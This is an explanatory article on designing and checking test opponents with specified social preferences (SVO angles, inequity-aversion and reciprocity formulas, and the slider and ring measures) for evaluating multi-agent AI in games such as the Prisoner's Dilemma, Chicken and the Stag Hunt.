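# Building test opponents with known social preferences to evaluate multi-agent AI

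## What a test opponent with a known social preference is

A test opponent is an agent that an evaluator builds to play with or against an AI system under test. Its social preference is known when the evaluator has set in advance how much it values the other player's payoff and its own. The opponent can be a few lines of code or a large trained model. The system under test, called the focal agent, plays with several such opponents in turn, some generous and some hostile, and the evaluator compares how it behaves with each. Evaluators use these opponents because an agent's score when playing with copies of itself is a poor predictor of how well it will do with different agents.

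*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem with a small bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. Two language-model agents divide coins over several rounds. In each round, both privately receive rock, paper or scissors; the agent with the winning hand values every coin at 10, the other at 1. Each sends one message, then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. The pair earns most if both tell the truth and the agent with the better hand takes every coin, and both benefit because good hands even out over time. Agents trained to raise the two players' combined earnings did almost exactly this and averaged 49.9 points a round with each other. When paired with greedy agents, trained only on their own earnings, these cooperators averaged 17.5 and the greedy agents 50.6. Two greedy agents playing each other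 earn 27.5 apiece, so the cooperators would have done better against them by being greedy too.

Another group in the same experiments learned by Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes the opponent's gains and losses into account. These agents earned less with their own kind, 41.6, but held greedy opponents to 30.0 and kept 26.2 for themselves. Ranked by self-play, meaning play against copies of oneself, the pure cooperators come out ahead; ranked by play against greedy company, they come out behind. And when the Advantage Alignment agents met the pure cooperators, they took 44.9 and left 37.1, a mild exploitation of generous partners that nobody could have read off the self-play score. (Results varied a good deal across the eight training runs, so the size of that last gap is uncertain.)

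The greedy agents took coins because doing so increased their own payoff. A hostile opponent gives up some of its own payoff to make the other player lose. This can happen in the Stag Hunt, an old example from game theory in which two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each hunter gets 4 if both choose stag, a hunter who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing. An agent that always hunts stag earns 4 with its copies or with any other partner who always hunts stag. A hostile opponent that foresees this and chooses hare gives up 2 points to reduce the agent's payoff from 4 to 0. A warier agent would switch to hare after one such round and earn 2 from then on, but testing each agent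 with its own copies wouldn't reveal this difference, because both would always hunt stag.

Leibo and colleagues saw much the same thing in trained agents playing an eight-player Stag Hunt. Some agents rewarded for the group's average payoff did about as well in self-play as agents rewarded individually, but scored close to random play against unfamiliar opponents. Their explanation is that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The shared reward helped in Clean Up, a game where players must leave an apple orchard to clean the river that everybody's apples depend on. There, only agents with the shared reward did significantly better than random.

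### Games, payoffs and players

A game is a set of rules that fixes what each player can do and what each player receives, called its payoff, for each combination of actions. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A reward is the number that a training algorithm is meant to increase.

In ordinary training, the reward is the payoff. One way to give a test opponent a social preference is to make the two differ. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* with a distinction from social psychology. The "given matrix" lists the payoffs in the rules. The player acts on the "effective matrix", which lists what those payoffs are worth to a player with its particular preference.

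In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing a player's social preference can reverse its best action even though the rules stay the same. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever it expects the other to do, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A player that values the sum of the two payoffs cooperates whatever it expects, since mutual cooperation is worth 6 to it, a lone defection by either player 4, and mutual defection 2.

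The Prisoner's Dilemma can't distinguish a selfish opponent from a hostile one that wants to beat its partner. Both defect, because defecting raises a player's own payoff while lowering the other's. Chicken is better for this. Both players get 3 if both give way. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 5, and if neither does, both get 0. Against a player determined not to give way, a selfish player gives way and gets 2, while a hostile player stands firm and accepts 0 to reduce the other's payoff from 5 to 0.

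A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this definition exactly. Chicken and the Stag Hunt fit it less closely but are still useful in tests. In Chicken, a player gains by acting selfishly only if the other yields, and in the Stag Hunt, the reason to choose the hare is fear of being left to hunt the stag alone. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for language-model agents in which one environment includes all three games.

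The test opponents that share a game with the focal agent form its background population. In Melting Pot, the suite of test games that Leibo and colleagues built, a game and a background population together make a "scenario". The focal agents may practise the game without limit, but *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) specifies that they have never met any individual in the background population, so they can't score well by having learned the habits of particular partners. Smith and colleagues applied this arrangement to language models and based their background players on familiar human patterns such as naive altruism and stubbornness. But a pattern like stubbornness is a way of behaving, and several different preferences could produce it.

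### Preference, belief, strategy and skill

A preference is the ranking of outcomes that drives an agent's choices. A belief is what the agent expects the other player to do. A strategy is a plan for responding to events. The best-known one is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Skill is the ability to understand the game and carry out a plan.

Suppose an agent defects in the fifth round of a repeated Stag Hunt by hunting hare. Several explanations would fit the log of that round equally well. The agent may want to finish ahead, since hunting hare while its partner hunts stag earns it 2 points more than its partner. It may value both payoffs equally but expect its partner to hunt hare, in which case hunting hare too earns the pair 4 points and hunting stag earns them 2. It may be playing tit-for-tat and responding to its partner's choice of hare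 in round four. Or it may have misunderstood the payoffs.

An evaluator can tell these agents apart by changing the circumstances. If the partner visibly commits to the stag before the agent moves, the pessimist will switch to stag but the competitor won't. If the partner goes back to hunting stag, the tit-for-tat player does the same a round later. A quiz on the rules is enough to identify the confused agent. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Fontana and colleagues included such a check when they had three language models play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against random opponents of varying hostility.

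An agent that passes the quiz may still lack skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models can understand an opponent but fail to act on that understanding. It also describes a prompting method meant to fix this, in which the model must predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. An agent with this weakness may have a correct belief and a friendly preference and still play badly. Smith and colleagues found other shortfalls in their contest, where every entry ran on the same fairly small model. Scenarios that required abilities such as persuasion or negotiation each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the best entries differed from a baseline agent mainly in persuasive ability. A low cooperation score can therefore come from an agent that prefers to cooperate but can't persuade others to agree.

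Strategy is the easiest of the four to mistake for preference. The same survey reports a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, by then an old model, defected permanently once its partner had defected, even if the partner later cooperated. A spiteful player might do this, but so might a selfish one that had decided threats keep partners honest. To measure this responsiveness directly, *SODE* (2026) takes the probability that an agent cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation and subtracts the probability that it cooperates after being exploited. A result near zero or below means that the agent keeps cooperating with partners who exploit it. The measure describes how the agent responds to betrayal but doesn't explain why it responds that way.

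A selfish player can also look cooperative. Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds of steady cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn 30 points and ten rounds of defection earn 13, so a wholly selfish player has good reason to cooperate nearly throughout. Dreber et al. (2014) describe the extent to which concern for others affects people's play in infinitely repeated games as largely unknown. Preference is a weak guide to action even in a single anonymous round, where players have no future rounds to consider. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, measured the social preferences of 100 people and then had them play one Prisoner's Dilemma. The correlation between preference and choice was 0.239, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. An evaluator therefore can't reliably infer an agent's preference from a few moves in a game.

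### The SVO angle

Social value orientation (SVO) expresses a social preference as an angle. On a chart with the agent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other player's payoff on the vertical axis, each way of sharing out money is a point. The agent's preference is an arrow from the centre, pointing in the direction the agent would like outcomes to move. At 0° the agent cares only about its own payoff, at 45° it weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other player's. If the arrow points below the horizontal, the agent wants the other player to lose. Offered several points, the agent chooses the one furthest in the arrow's direction.

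Murphy and colleagues built their questionnaire around four points on such a chart, one for each of the orientations that researchers mention most. The points lie on or very close to a circle centred on 50 for each player.

| Orientation | Angle | Agent receives | Other receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 50 | 100 |
| Cooperative (prosocial) | 45° | 85 | 85 |
| Individualistic | 0° | 100 | 50 |
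| Competitive | −45° | 85 | 15 |

The competitive row corresponds to the hostile opponent described earlier. Compared with the individualistic row, the agent gives up 15 of its own payoff to reduce the other player's by 35.

The idea comes from social psychology. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock devised decomposed games to observe people's preferences separately from their beliefs. In these games, one person chooses between ways of dividing money and the other has no move. The chooser has nothing to predict and nobody can retaliate, so beliefs and strategy don't affect the choice. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston placed such choices on a circle, which replaced a handful of personality types with a continuous scale, the angle. McKee and colleagues brought the angle into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards) in 2020, giving their agents extra reward for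 getting closer to a target angle. They used only angles between 0° and 90°, which leaves out hostility.

An angle of 45° can't distinguish an agent that prefers a large total payoff from one that prefers equal shares, two motives that Murphy and colleagues separate. A single angle also can't describe an agent whose preference changes with the history of play, such as one that is generous until somebody cheats it.

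### What "controlled" demands

An opponent is controlled only if the evaluator states its preference before building it, for instance as an assigned angle of 45°, and then writes that preference into its reward, rule or prompt. The evaluator then checks that the angle measured from the opponent's choices is close to the assigned one. It makes sense to vary the angle across opponents only after this check, while keeping the game and everything else about the opponents the same.

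Leibo and colleagues followed a similar order but used target behaviours instead of angles. The designer first decided how a background player should act, then chose rewards to produce that behaviour. After training, each candidate played 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed players, and the team discarded those that had not learned the intended behaviour.

It is hard to change an opponent's preference while keeping everything else the same, because its skill can change too. In Melting Pot's cooking games, where players must work together to prepare recipes, the agents trained on shared reward never learned to do their part. They made poor partners, even though their reward rose whenever a partner did well. If an evaluator used them as the generous opponents in a test alongside competent selfish ones, the focal agent might earn less with the generous opponents, and the evaluator might blame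 it for their lack of skill.

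## Choosing the preference and writing it as a formula

An evaluator who wants a generous opponent must first decide how generous it should be, and towards whom. This preference is usually written as a utility function, a formula that takes what each player receives and returns a single number, which the opponent tries to make as large as possible. Two formulas can share a label such as "45°" and still produce opponents that act differently in the same game, so choosing the formula is part of choosing the preference.

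### The linear reward

The simplest formula multiplies each payoff by a fixed weight and adds the results. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave trained agents this version, where θ is the assigned angle:

reward = own payoff × cos θ + mean payoff of the others × sin θ

At 0°, the weights on the opponent's own points and its partner's points are 1 and 0. At 45°, both are about 0.71. At −45°, the second weight is −0.71, so the opponent gains as much when its partner loses a point as when it wins one itself.

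Some researchers use weights that sum to one. *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (2011) puts weight 1 − Q on a player's own income and Q on its co-players'. With two players, θ and Q describe the same preference when tan θ = Q/(1 − Q), so 45° corresponds to Q = 0.5. The Q scale is awkward for hostile opponents because Q goes to minus infinity as the angle falls toward −45°.

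A linear opponent will give up as much as tan θ points of its own to give its partner one more point, or 0.58 points at 30°. This rate is the same whether the partner is far ahead, has nothing, or has just cheated.

### Where the three games change

That rate is enough to work out what a linear opponent does in a single round. The payoffs come from Madhushani and colleagues and are written for the row player, with cooperation first: Prisoner's Dilemma [3, 0; 5, 1], Chicken [3, 2; 5, 0] and Stag Hunt [4, 0; 2, 2]. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 if both defect. Cooperating means giving way in Chicken and hunting stag in the Stag Hunt.

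Suppose the opponent knows what its partner will do and is considering a switch from defection to cooperation. If switching lowers its own payoff by c points and raises its partner's by b points, the opponent prefers to switch when b sin θ > c cos θ, or equivalently when tan θ > c/b. If switching raises the opponent's own payoff too, c is negative, and so is the threshold c/b.

| Game | Partner's choice | Change in own payoff | Change in partner's payoff | Opponent cooperates above |
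|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | −2 | +3 | 33.7° |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | −1 | +4 | 14.0° |
| Chicken | Cooperates | −2 | +1 | 63.4° |
| Chicken | Defects | +2 | +5 | −21.8° |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | +2 | +4 | −26.6° |
| Stag Hunt | Defects | −2 | 0 | No angle below 90° |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent below 14.0° defects whatever it expects its partner to do, and one above 33.7° cooperates whatever it expects. Between those angles, its best move is the opposite of the one it expects from its partner, because helping a defector gives up 1 point for a partner's gain of 4, while helping a cooperator gives up 2 points for a gain of 3. Two players with angles in this range are in effect playing Chicken. An evaluator who assigned 20° hoping for a mildly friendly opponent would get one that defects against partners it expects to cooperate and cooperates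 with those it expects to defect. The focal agent would do best against this opponent by being known to defect.

Chicken keeps its structure over a much wider range, from −21.8° to 63.4°. Below that range, the opponent stands firm whatever it expects the other player to do. Two such players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least down to −45°, where they are indifferent between both giving way and both standing firm. Above 63.4°, the opponent always gives way.

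The Stag Hunt behaves differently again. If the partner hunts hare, switching to stag costs the opponent 2 and brings the partner nothing, so even a very generous opponent hunts hare too. If the partner hunts stag, anyone above −26.6° joins in. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone, all the way from −26.6° to 90°. The angle does change how much confidence the opponent needs. Let p be the probability it gives to its partner hunting stag. Hunting stag gains it 2 cos θ + 4 sin θ with probability p and loses it 2 cos θ otherwise, so it breaks even at

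p = 1 / (2 + 2 tan θ)

This comes to 50% at 0° and about 18% at 60°. The same calculation for the other two games shows how eight opponents, spaced evenly by angle, behave. An opponent believes its partner will cooperate with probability p, and each entry containing p states when the opponent itself cooperates.

| Assigned angle | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | Defects | Defects | Defects |
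| −15° | Defects | p below 23% | p above 68% |
| 0° | Defects | p below 50% | p above 50% |
| 15° | p below 6% | p below 66% | p above 39% |
| 30° | p below 83% | p below 77% | p above 32% |
| 45° | Cooperates | p below 88% | p above 25% |
| 60° | Cooperates | p below 98% | p above 18% |
| 75° | Cooperates | Cooperates | p above 11% |

Equal steps in angle don't produce equal changes in behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly all the change occurs between 15° and 30°, and opponents at 45°, 60° and 75° behave identically. In the Stag Hunt, the angle alone doesn't determine the opponent's move: an opponent at 0° hunts stag if it expects the focal agent to do so, and one at 60° hunts hare if it expects the focal agent to hunt hare. The evaluator therefore has to fix the opponent's belief as well as its angle, or let it see the focal agent's move first.

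The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 4 instead of 5, as in the version Leibo and colleagues used, both thresholds are 18.4° and the range of angles where the game resembles Chicken disappears. Evenly spaced angles can easily miss a region or cluster in one, so it makes sense to compute the thresholds first and then place at least one opponent in each region.

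Other researchers have calculated similar thresholds in different units. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calculates the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep and still resolve the dilemma, if they exchange the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that share is 60%, which is equivalent to the 33.7° threshold. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives altruism thresholds for the same three kinds of game from the logarithms of payoffs. Logarithms require positive payoffs, so an evaluator would have to add a positive number to the zeros in these matrices before using this method.

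All of this concerns a single round. In a repeated game, where even selfish players may cooperate, the angle at which behaviour changes may be much lower.

### Aiming at a target split

McKee and colleagues wrote the angle into their agents' reward in another way. Their formula first turns the payoffs into a "reward angle":

reward angle = arctan (mean payoff of the others / own payoff)

It then subtracts a penalty for the distance between that angle and the assigned one:

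utility = own payoff − w × |assigned angle − reward angle|

The weight w sets how much the split matters compared with the opponent's own points. At 45°, the penalty is zero whenever the shares are equal, however small they are, so this opponent favors equality, whereas a linear opponent at 45° favors a larger total.

The two formulas produce different behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With w = 3 and angles in radians, a 45° opponent using the reward-angle formula values mutual cooperation at the full 3 because the split is equal. Defecting alone gives it 5 points at a reward angle of 0°, for a utility of about 2.6, so it cooperates with a cooperator. Against a defector, cooperating is worth about −2.4 and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. The linear 45° opponent cooperates in both cases. An evaluator who read "45°" in a methods section could therefore pick the wrong formula and build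 a different opponent.

A target of 0° gives an even odder result. The penalty vanishes only when the others receive nothing, so with w = 3 this supposedly individualistic opponent is hostile, preferring 1 point for itself and none for its partner over 3 points each. A purely selfish opponent needs w = 0.

The reward angle also ignores the size of the payoffs, as McKee and colleagues note. Two players with 1 point each and two with 100 each both have an angle of 45°. But the opponent's own payoff grows with the stakes, so doubling every payoff in a game halves the preference's weight relative to the payoff. McKee and colleagues chose w separately for their two games, 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other, by looking for the value at which groups of altruistic agents earned most. Using 0.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above would have almost no effect, because defecting against a cooperator gains the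 opponent 2 points and the penalty would be only 0.16.

Zeros and losses also cause problems. When both players stand firm in Chicken, each gets 0, and the angle of that outcome is undefined. Because the formula uses only a ratio, a loss of 1 each has the same angle as a gain of 1 each. The linear reward has none of these problems and is probably the better default unless the evaluator wants an opponent that cares about shares.

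### Envy and guilt

Economists have a cleaner way to write a dislike of unequal shares. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), start from a player's own payoff and subtract something for each kind of inequality. For two players:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead)

Only one of the two subtractions applies at a time. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. With more players, the formula averages each kind of gap over all the others, so that inequality matters equally in small and large groups. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At β = 1, it would throw a dollar away just to narrow its lead, which they thought very implausible. They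 set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other lose $1.25.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gives the opponent 5 − 5β, and cooperating gives it 3, so it cooperates with a cooperator when β is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector gives it −5α, which is always worse than the 1 it gets by defecting. An opponent with enough guilt therefore prefers to match its partner's move. With α and β both at 0.6, it cooperates when it is at least 80% sure that its partner will.

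No single angle in a linear SVO formula can make an agent both cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the first requires an angle above 33.7° and the second an angle below 14.0°. *Social Preferences*, a survey by Fehr and Charness (2024), notes more generally that SVO treats a person as either benevolent or envious, while people in experiments are often benevolent when ahead and malevolent when behind.

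Unlike generosity, inequity aversion can make an opponent less cooperative than a selfish one. In the Stag Hunt, an opponent with α = 1 and β = 0.5 needs 57% confidence in its partner before it will hunt stag, more than a selfish opponent needs, because getting nothing while the other gets 2 now carries an added penalty for being behind. In Chicken, an opponent with α above two thirds stands firm against a partner who stands firm, as a hostile one would. To tell envy from hostility, the evaluator has to look at how the opponent acts when it is ahead.

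Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but they exclude such players from their model because these players hardly affected the outcome in the experiments they examined. An evaluator building hostile opponents can include them by making β negative.

### One formula for several types

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put most of these preferences into one two-player formula. In it, m is the weight on the other player's payoff:

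utility = (1 − m) × own payoff + m × other's payoff

The weight m equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when it is behind, and it falls by a further amount κ if the other player has misbehaved. (Charness and Rabin write θ for κ, a letter already taken by the angle.) Leaving misbehaviour aside, the signs of ρ and σ give the type:

| Type | Weights | What the player wants |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | ρ = σ = 0 | A high payoff for itself |
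| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | To do well compared with the other |
| Difference-averse | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | A high payoff and a small gap |
| Social-welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | More for both, especially whoever has less |

Fehr and Schmidt's two-player model corresponds to the difference-averse row, with ρ = β and σ = −α. The linear SVO reward is the special case in which ρ and σ are equal. This explains the two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent cooperates with a cooperator if ρ is above 0.4 and with a defector if σ is above 0.2, and these weights correspond to SVO angles of 33.7° and 14.0°. Charness and Rabin's formula lets the evaluator set the two weights separately, whereas changing the SVO angle changes both together.

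If the opponents are meant to resemble people, the evaluator has to pick a row, and economists disagree about which one fits. Charness and Rabin gave some participants a choice between 400 for each player and an unequal split of 375 for the chooser and 750 for the other. Half took the unequal split, which an inequity-averse person would never do. Across their 29 games, Charness and Rabin concluded that earlier work had exaggerated how much people want to reduce inequality. But their participants were students, and Fehr and Charness report later studies in which 7% to 12% of students were inequality averse, compared with 23% to 68% of people in broad population samples. This shift in emphasis is more persuasive because Charness co-wrote both papers.

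Fehr and Charness also give average weights from a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which covered 297 estimates: 0.33 on the other's payoff when ahead and −0.53 when behind. In dictator games alone, where one person divides money and the other has no say, the averages were 0.39 and −0.27. An evaluator could start from these averages, but small errors in them can change how an opponent plays. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight of 0.4, so an "average human" opponent with a weight of 0.39 would always defect, even though the difference is well within the estimate's margin of error. A set of opponents whose weights vary around the average would be more realistic.

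### Why reciprocity needs more than a fixed weight

Every formula so far, apart from the misbehaviour term, depends only on who receives what, but reciprocity also depends on how the players reached that outcome. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which one player proposed a split of 10 and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. When the proposer could have offered 5 each but chose to keep 8, 44% of responders rejected the offer. When the proposer had no alternative to keeping 8, only 18% did. The responders faced the same payoffs in both cases, so any formula that uses payoffs alone must give the same answer in both, whatever its weights.

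Matthew Rabin's 1993 model includes intentions in the formula. It adds a term to a player's own payoff that is proportional to the player's kindness multiplied by the kindness the player believes the other is showing. Kindness is positive and unkindness is negative, so the player gains by returning either one. The model explains a good deal, but it requires the opponent to hold beliefs about the other's intentions. Fehr and Charness also point out that it often allows several equilibria in very simple games, some of them strange. This may make it unsuitable for an evaluator who wants to predict what an opponent will do.

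Charness and Rabin's misbehaviour term is cruder and easier to control. With κ set to 0.3, an opponent whose weight on its partner's payoff is 0.45, whether ahead or behind, has a linear angle of about 39° towards a partner in good standing and always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After its partner defects, the weight drops to 0.15 and the angle to 10°, at which the opponent always defects. The evaluator still has to define misbehaviour. An opponent that counts only a defection in the last round forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again, while one that counts any past defection never forgives. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* replaces this switch with an emotional state that moves between gratitude and resentment as the other player's conduct changes, which would suit an opponent meant to grow resentful gradually.

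An inequity-averse opponent can look reciprocal in an ordinary log, since it too cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The two behave differently when a coin toss forces the partner to defect. The inequity-averse opponent still defects to avoid falling behind, while a reciprocal one has no unkind choice to punish. In an experiment of this kind by Charness, people playing workers received a wage and chose how much costly effort to give in return. They gave less effort for a low wage when an employer had chosen it than when a random device had. At high wages, the source of the wage made little difference. This suggests that an opponent modelled on people should punish unkindness more reliably than it rewards kindness.

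### Preferences about particular co-players

With three or more players, the opponent may care about some and not others. The natural way to write this is a table of weights, with a row for each player and a column for each player's payoff. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses such a table, called a reward transformation matrix. Each player's new reward is the sum of all the players' payoffs, each multiplied by its weight in that player's row. If every player gives a weight of 1 to its own payoff and 0 to the others, everyone is selfish.

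Suppose an opponent, its ally and the focal agent share a game. These weights make the opponent and the ally a team that is indifferent to the focal agent, which is itself selfish:

| | Opponent's payoff | Ally's payoff | Focal agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Focal agent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the last entry in the opponent's row to a negative number would make the opponent hostile to the focal agent but loyal to its ally. No single angle can describe that combination, because the linear reward gives every other agent equal weight. The matrix can also be asymmetric, so that the opponent cares about an ally that doesn't care about it.

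To train reciprocal agents, Baker drew new weights at random for every episode and showed the agents only a noisy version of them. For a test opponent, the evaluator would normally fix the weights. Baker also divided each row of weights by its sum to keep rewards on one scale. This works for the positive weights in those experiments but fails for a row such as (1, −1), which sums to zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids the problem.

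Writing out every weight is tedious in large groups, so some researchers assign weights by relationship instead. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a network and gave each agent up to three weights: one for its direct neighbours, one for neighbours who form a closed triangle with it, and one for neighbours on the shortest path to the best-connected agent. A neighbour in two of these categories counts twice. Both the matrix and the network weights describe fixed preferences, so an opponent that turns against whoever cheats it also needs a misbehaviour term for each co-player.

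### Group size, timing, scale and mixtures

Two opponents with the same formula and the same angle can still differ, for example if one averages the other players' payoffs and the second adds them up. Madhushani and colleagues average, and Gao and Ventresca add. In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game that Madhushani and colleagues used, eating a red mushroom gives the eater 1 point, while eating a blue one gives the eater nothing and divides 0.75 points among the other four. Counting only these immediate rewards, a linear opponent prefers blue above 79.4° if it averages and above 53.1° if it adds, so a 60° opponent would eat red if it averages and blue if it adds. Averaging keeps the balance between self and others steady as the group grows, but each other player counts for less. If the opponent adds, each player's weight stays the same, so the combined payoffs of a large group can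 far outweigh its own.

The linear reward gives the same total whether the formula is applied at every step or once at the end, though a learning agent learns more easily from frequent rewards. With the other formulas, the timing can change which outcome the opponent prefers. In repeated Chicken, two players who take turns giving way earn 7 each over two rounds, and two who both give way every time earn 6. An inequity-averse opponent that compares totals at the end sees no inequality and prefers taking turns. If it compares payoffs after every round, the gap of 3 in each round of turn-taking lowers its reward, and it prefers that both give way every time whenever α and β together exceed one third. The target-angle formula has a related problem in games where players collect apples one at a time. The angle would fluctuate wildly from step to step, so McKee and colleagues smoothed the rewards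 over time before computing it.

Multiplying the whole linear reward by a positive constant doesn't change which option is best, so reward scale doesn't affect an opponent that always picks its best option. Scale does matter for an opponent that chooses with some randomness, because larger rewards make its choices less random, and for one that learns. Cosine and sine weights change the scale as the angle changes. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 3 at 0° and about 4.2 at 45°, while weights that sum to one keep it at 3. Madhushani and colleagues used PopArt, a method that adjusts for differences in reward scale during learning. Whatever the method, the evaluator should make sure that a 45° opponent isn't better trained than a selfish one merely because its rewards were bigger.

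A "mixed" orientation, halfway between selfish and prosocial, could mean several things. It could be a single angle of 22.5°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that opponent defects if it thinks its partner is more than about 46% likely to cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. It could also be a mixture of types, half at 0° and half at 45°, in which half the opponents cooperate and half defect, whatever they expect their partners to do. The average cooperation rate could make this mixture look moderate, though no opponent in it is. McKee and colleagues did something between the two, drawing 30 angles from a bell curve around a chosen mean with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. Mixed could also mean 45° towards one co-player and 0° towards another, which requires a separate weight for each co-player.

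If the evaluator chooses a mixture, the timing of the draw affects what the focal agent can learn. Drawing the type once per episode gives the agent a consistent partner that it can learn to recognise. If the type is redrawn each round, the opponent cooperates at random, and the agent can learn only the opponent's probability of cooperating.

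## Measuring a social preference

An evaluator who builds an opponent from a formula still needs to check what preference it ended up with. Measuring people's preferences is harder because they have no assigned angle to compare the result with. Psychologists widely use three questionnaires for this. All three consist of decomposed games, but they differ in the splits they offer and in how they score the answers.

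### The ring and triple-dominance measures

The ring measure, which Wim Liebrand introduced in 1984, has 24 questions. Each offers two neighbouring points on a circle around zero, so some options take money away from one person or both. Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau (2018), in *Modeling agent’s preferences by its designer’s social value orientation*, give a sample question: 26 for the chooser and 97 for the other person, or 38 and 92. Taking the second option gains the chooser 12 and costs the other person 5. The tester adds up all 24 choices and computes:

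angle = arctan (total to other / total to self)

A program should use the two-argument arctangent here, because a plain ratio gives the same answer for an agent that harms the other to benefit itself and for one that harms itself to benefit the other.

The ring covers every possible angle, including hostile ones. Its questions are 15° apart, so an opponent that follows the linear reward from the previous section without error scores within 7.5° of its assigned angle.

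The triple-dominance measure has nine questions with three options each. One option gives the chooser the most (individualistic), another gives the pair the most in total (cooperative), and the third puts the chooser furthest ahead (competitive). For example, the options could be 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other person, 85 each, or 85 for the chooser and 15 for the other. Anyone who picks the same kind of option at least six times gets that label, and everyone else gets none. Murphy and colleagues gave people this test twice, a week apart, and 18% got no label the first time and 3% the second. Because the test gives only a category, it can't show whether an opponent assigned an angle of 30° measures 30° or 50°.

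### The slider measure

Murphy and colleagues designed the slider measure to give a finer score with fewer questions. Its six items are the six lines that join the four points in the earlier table of orientations. The paper version offers nine evenly spaced splits along each line, from one end to the other, and the chooser marks a favourite. The last column of the table below gives the angle at which an opponent with a linear reward would switch from choosing one end of the line to choosing the other.

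| Item | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Linear opponent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 0° |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | −23.2° |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 66.8° |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 22.4° |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 45° |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 23.2° |

The tester averages what the chooser kept and what it gave over the six items, then computes:

SVO = arctan ((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

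Subtracting 50 from each average means the angle is measured from the centre of the circle on which the four points lie. If an agent keeps 85 and gives 70 on average, the angle is arctan(20/35), or about 29.7°, which counts as prosocial.

The boundaries between labels come from working out how an ideal member of each type would answer. A perfect altruist scores 61.39°. Someone who maximises the joint total scores between 37.09° and 52.91°, because every split in item 5 adds up to 150 and any of them will do. A purely selfish person scores between −7.82° and 7.82°, because item 1 always pays the chooser 85, and a perfect competitor scores −16.26°. Murphy and colleagues put each boundary halfway between neighbouring types. The ring's boundaries are in different places:

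| Label | Slider | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | 67.5° to 112.5° |
| Prosocial or cooperative | 22.45° to 57.15° | 22.5° to 67.5° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | −67.5° to −22.5° |

Labels therefore don't transfer between instruments. A score of 60° is altruistic on the slider and cooperative on the ring. A perfectly competitive person scores −16.26° on the slider, which would count as individualistic by the ring's boundaries. Murphy and colleagues found that even when the same people took both tests and each test used its own boundaries, the labels agreed only 75% of the time.

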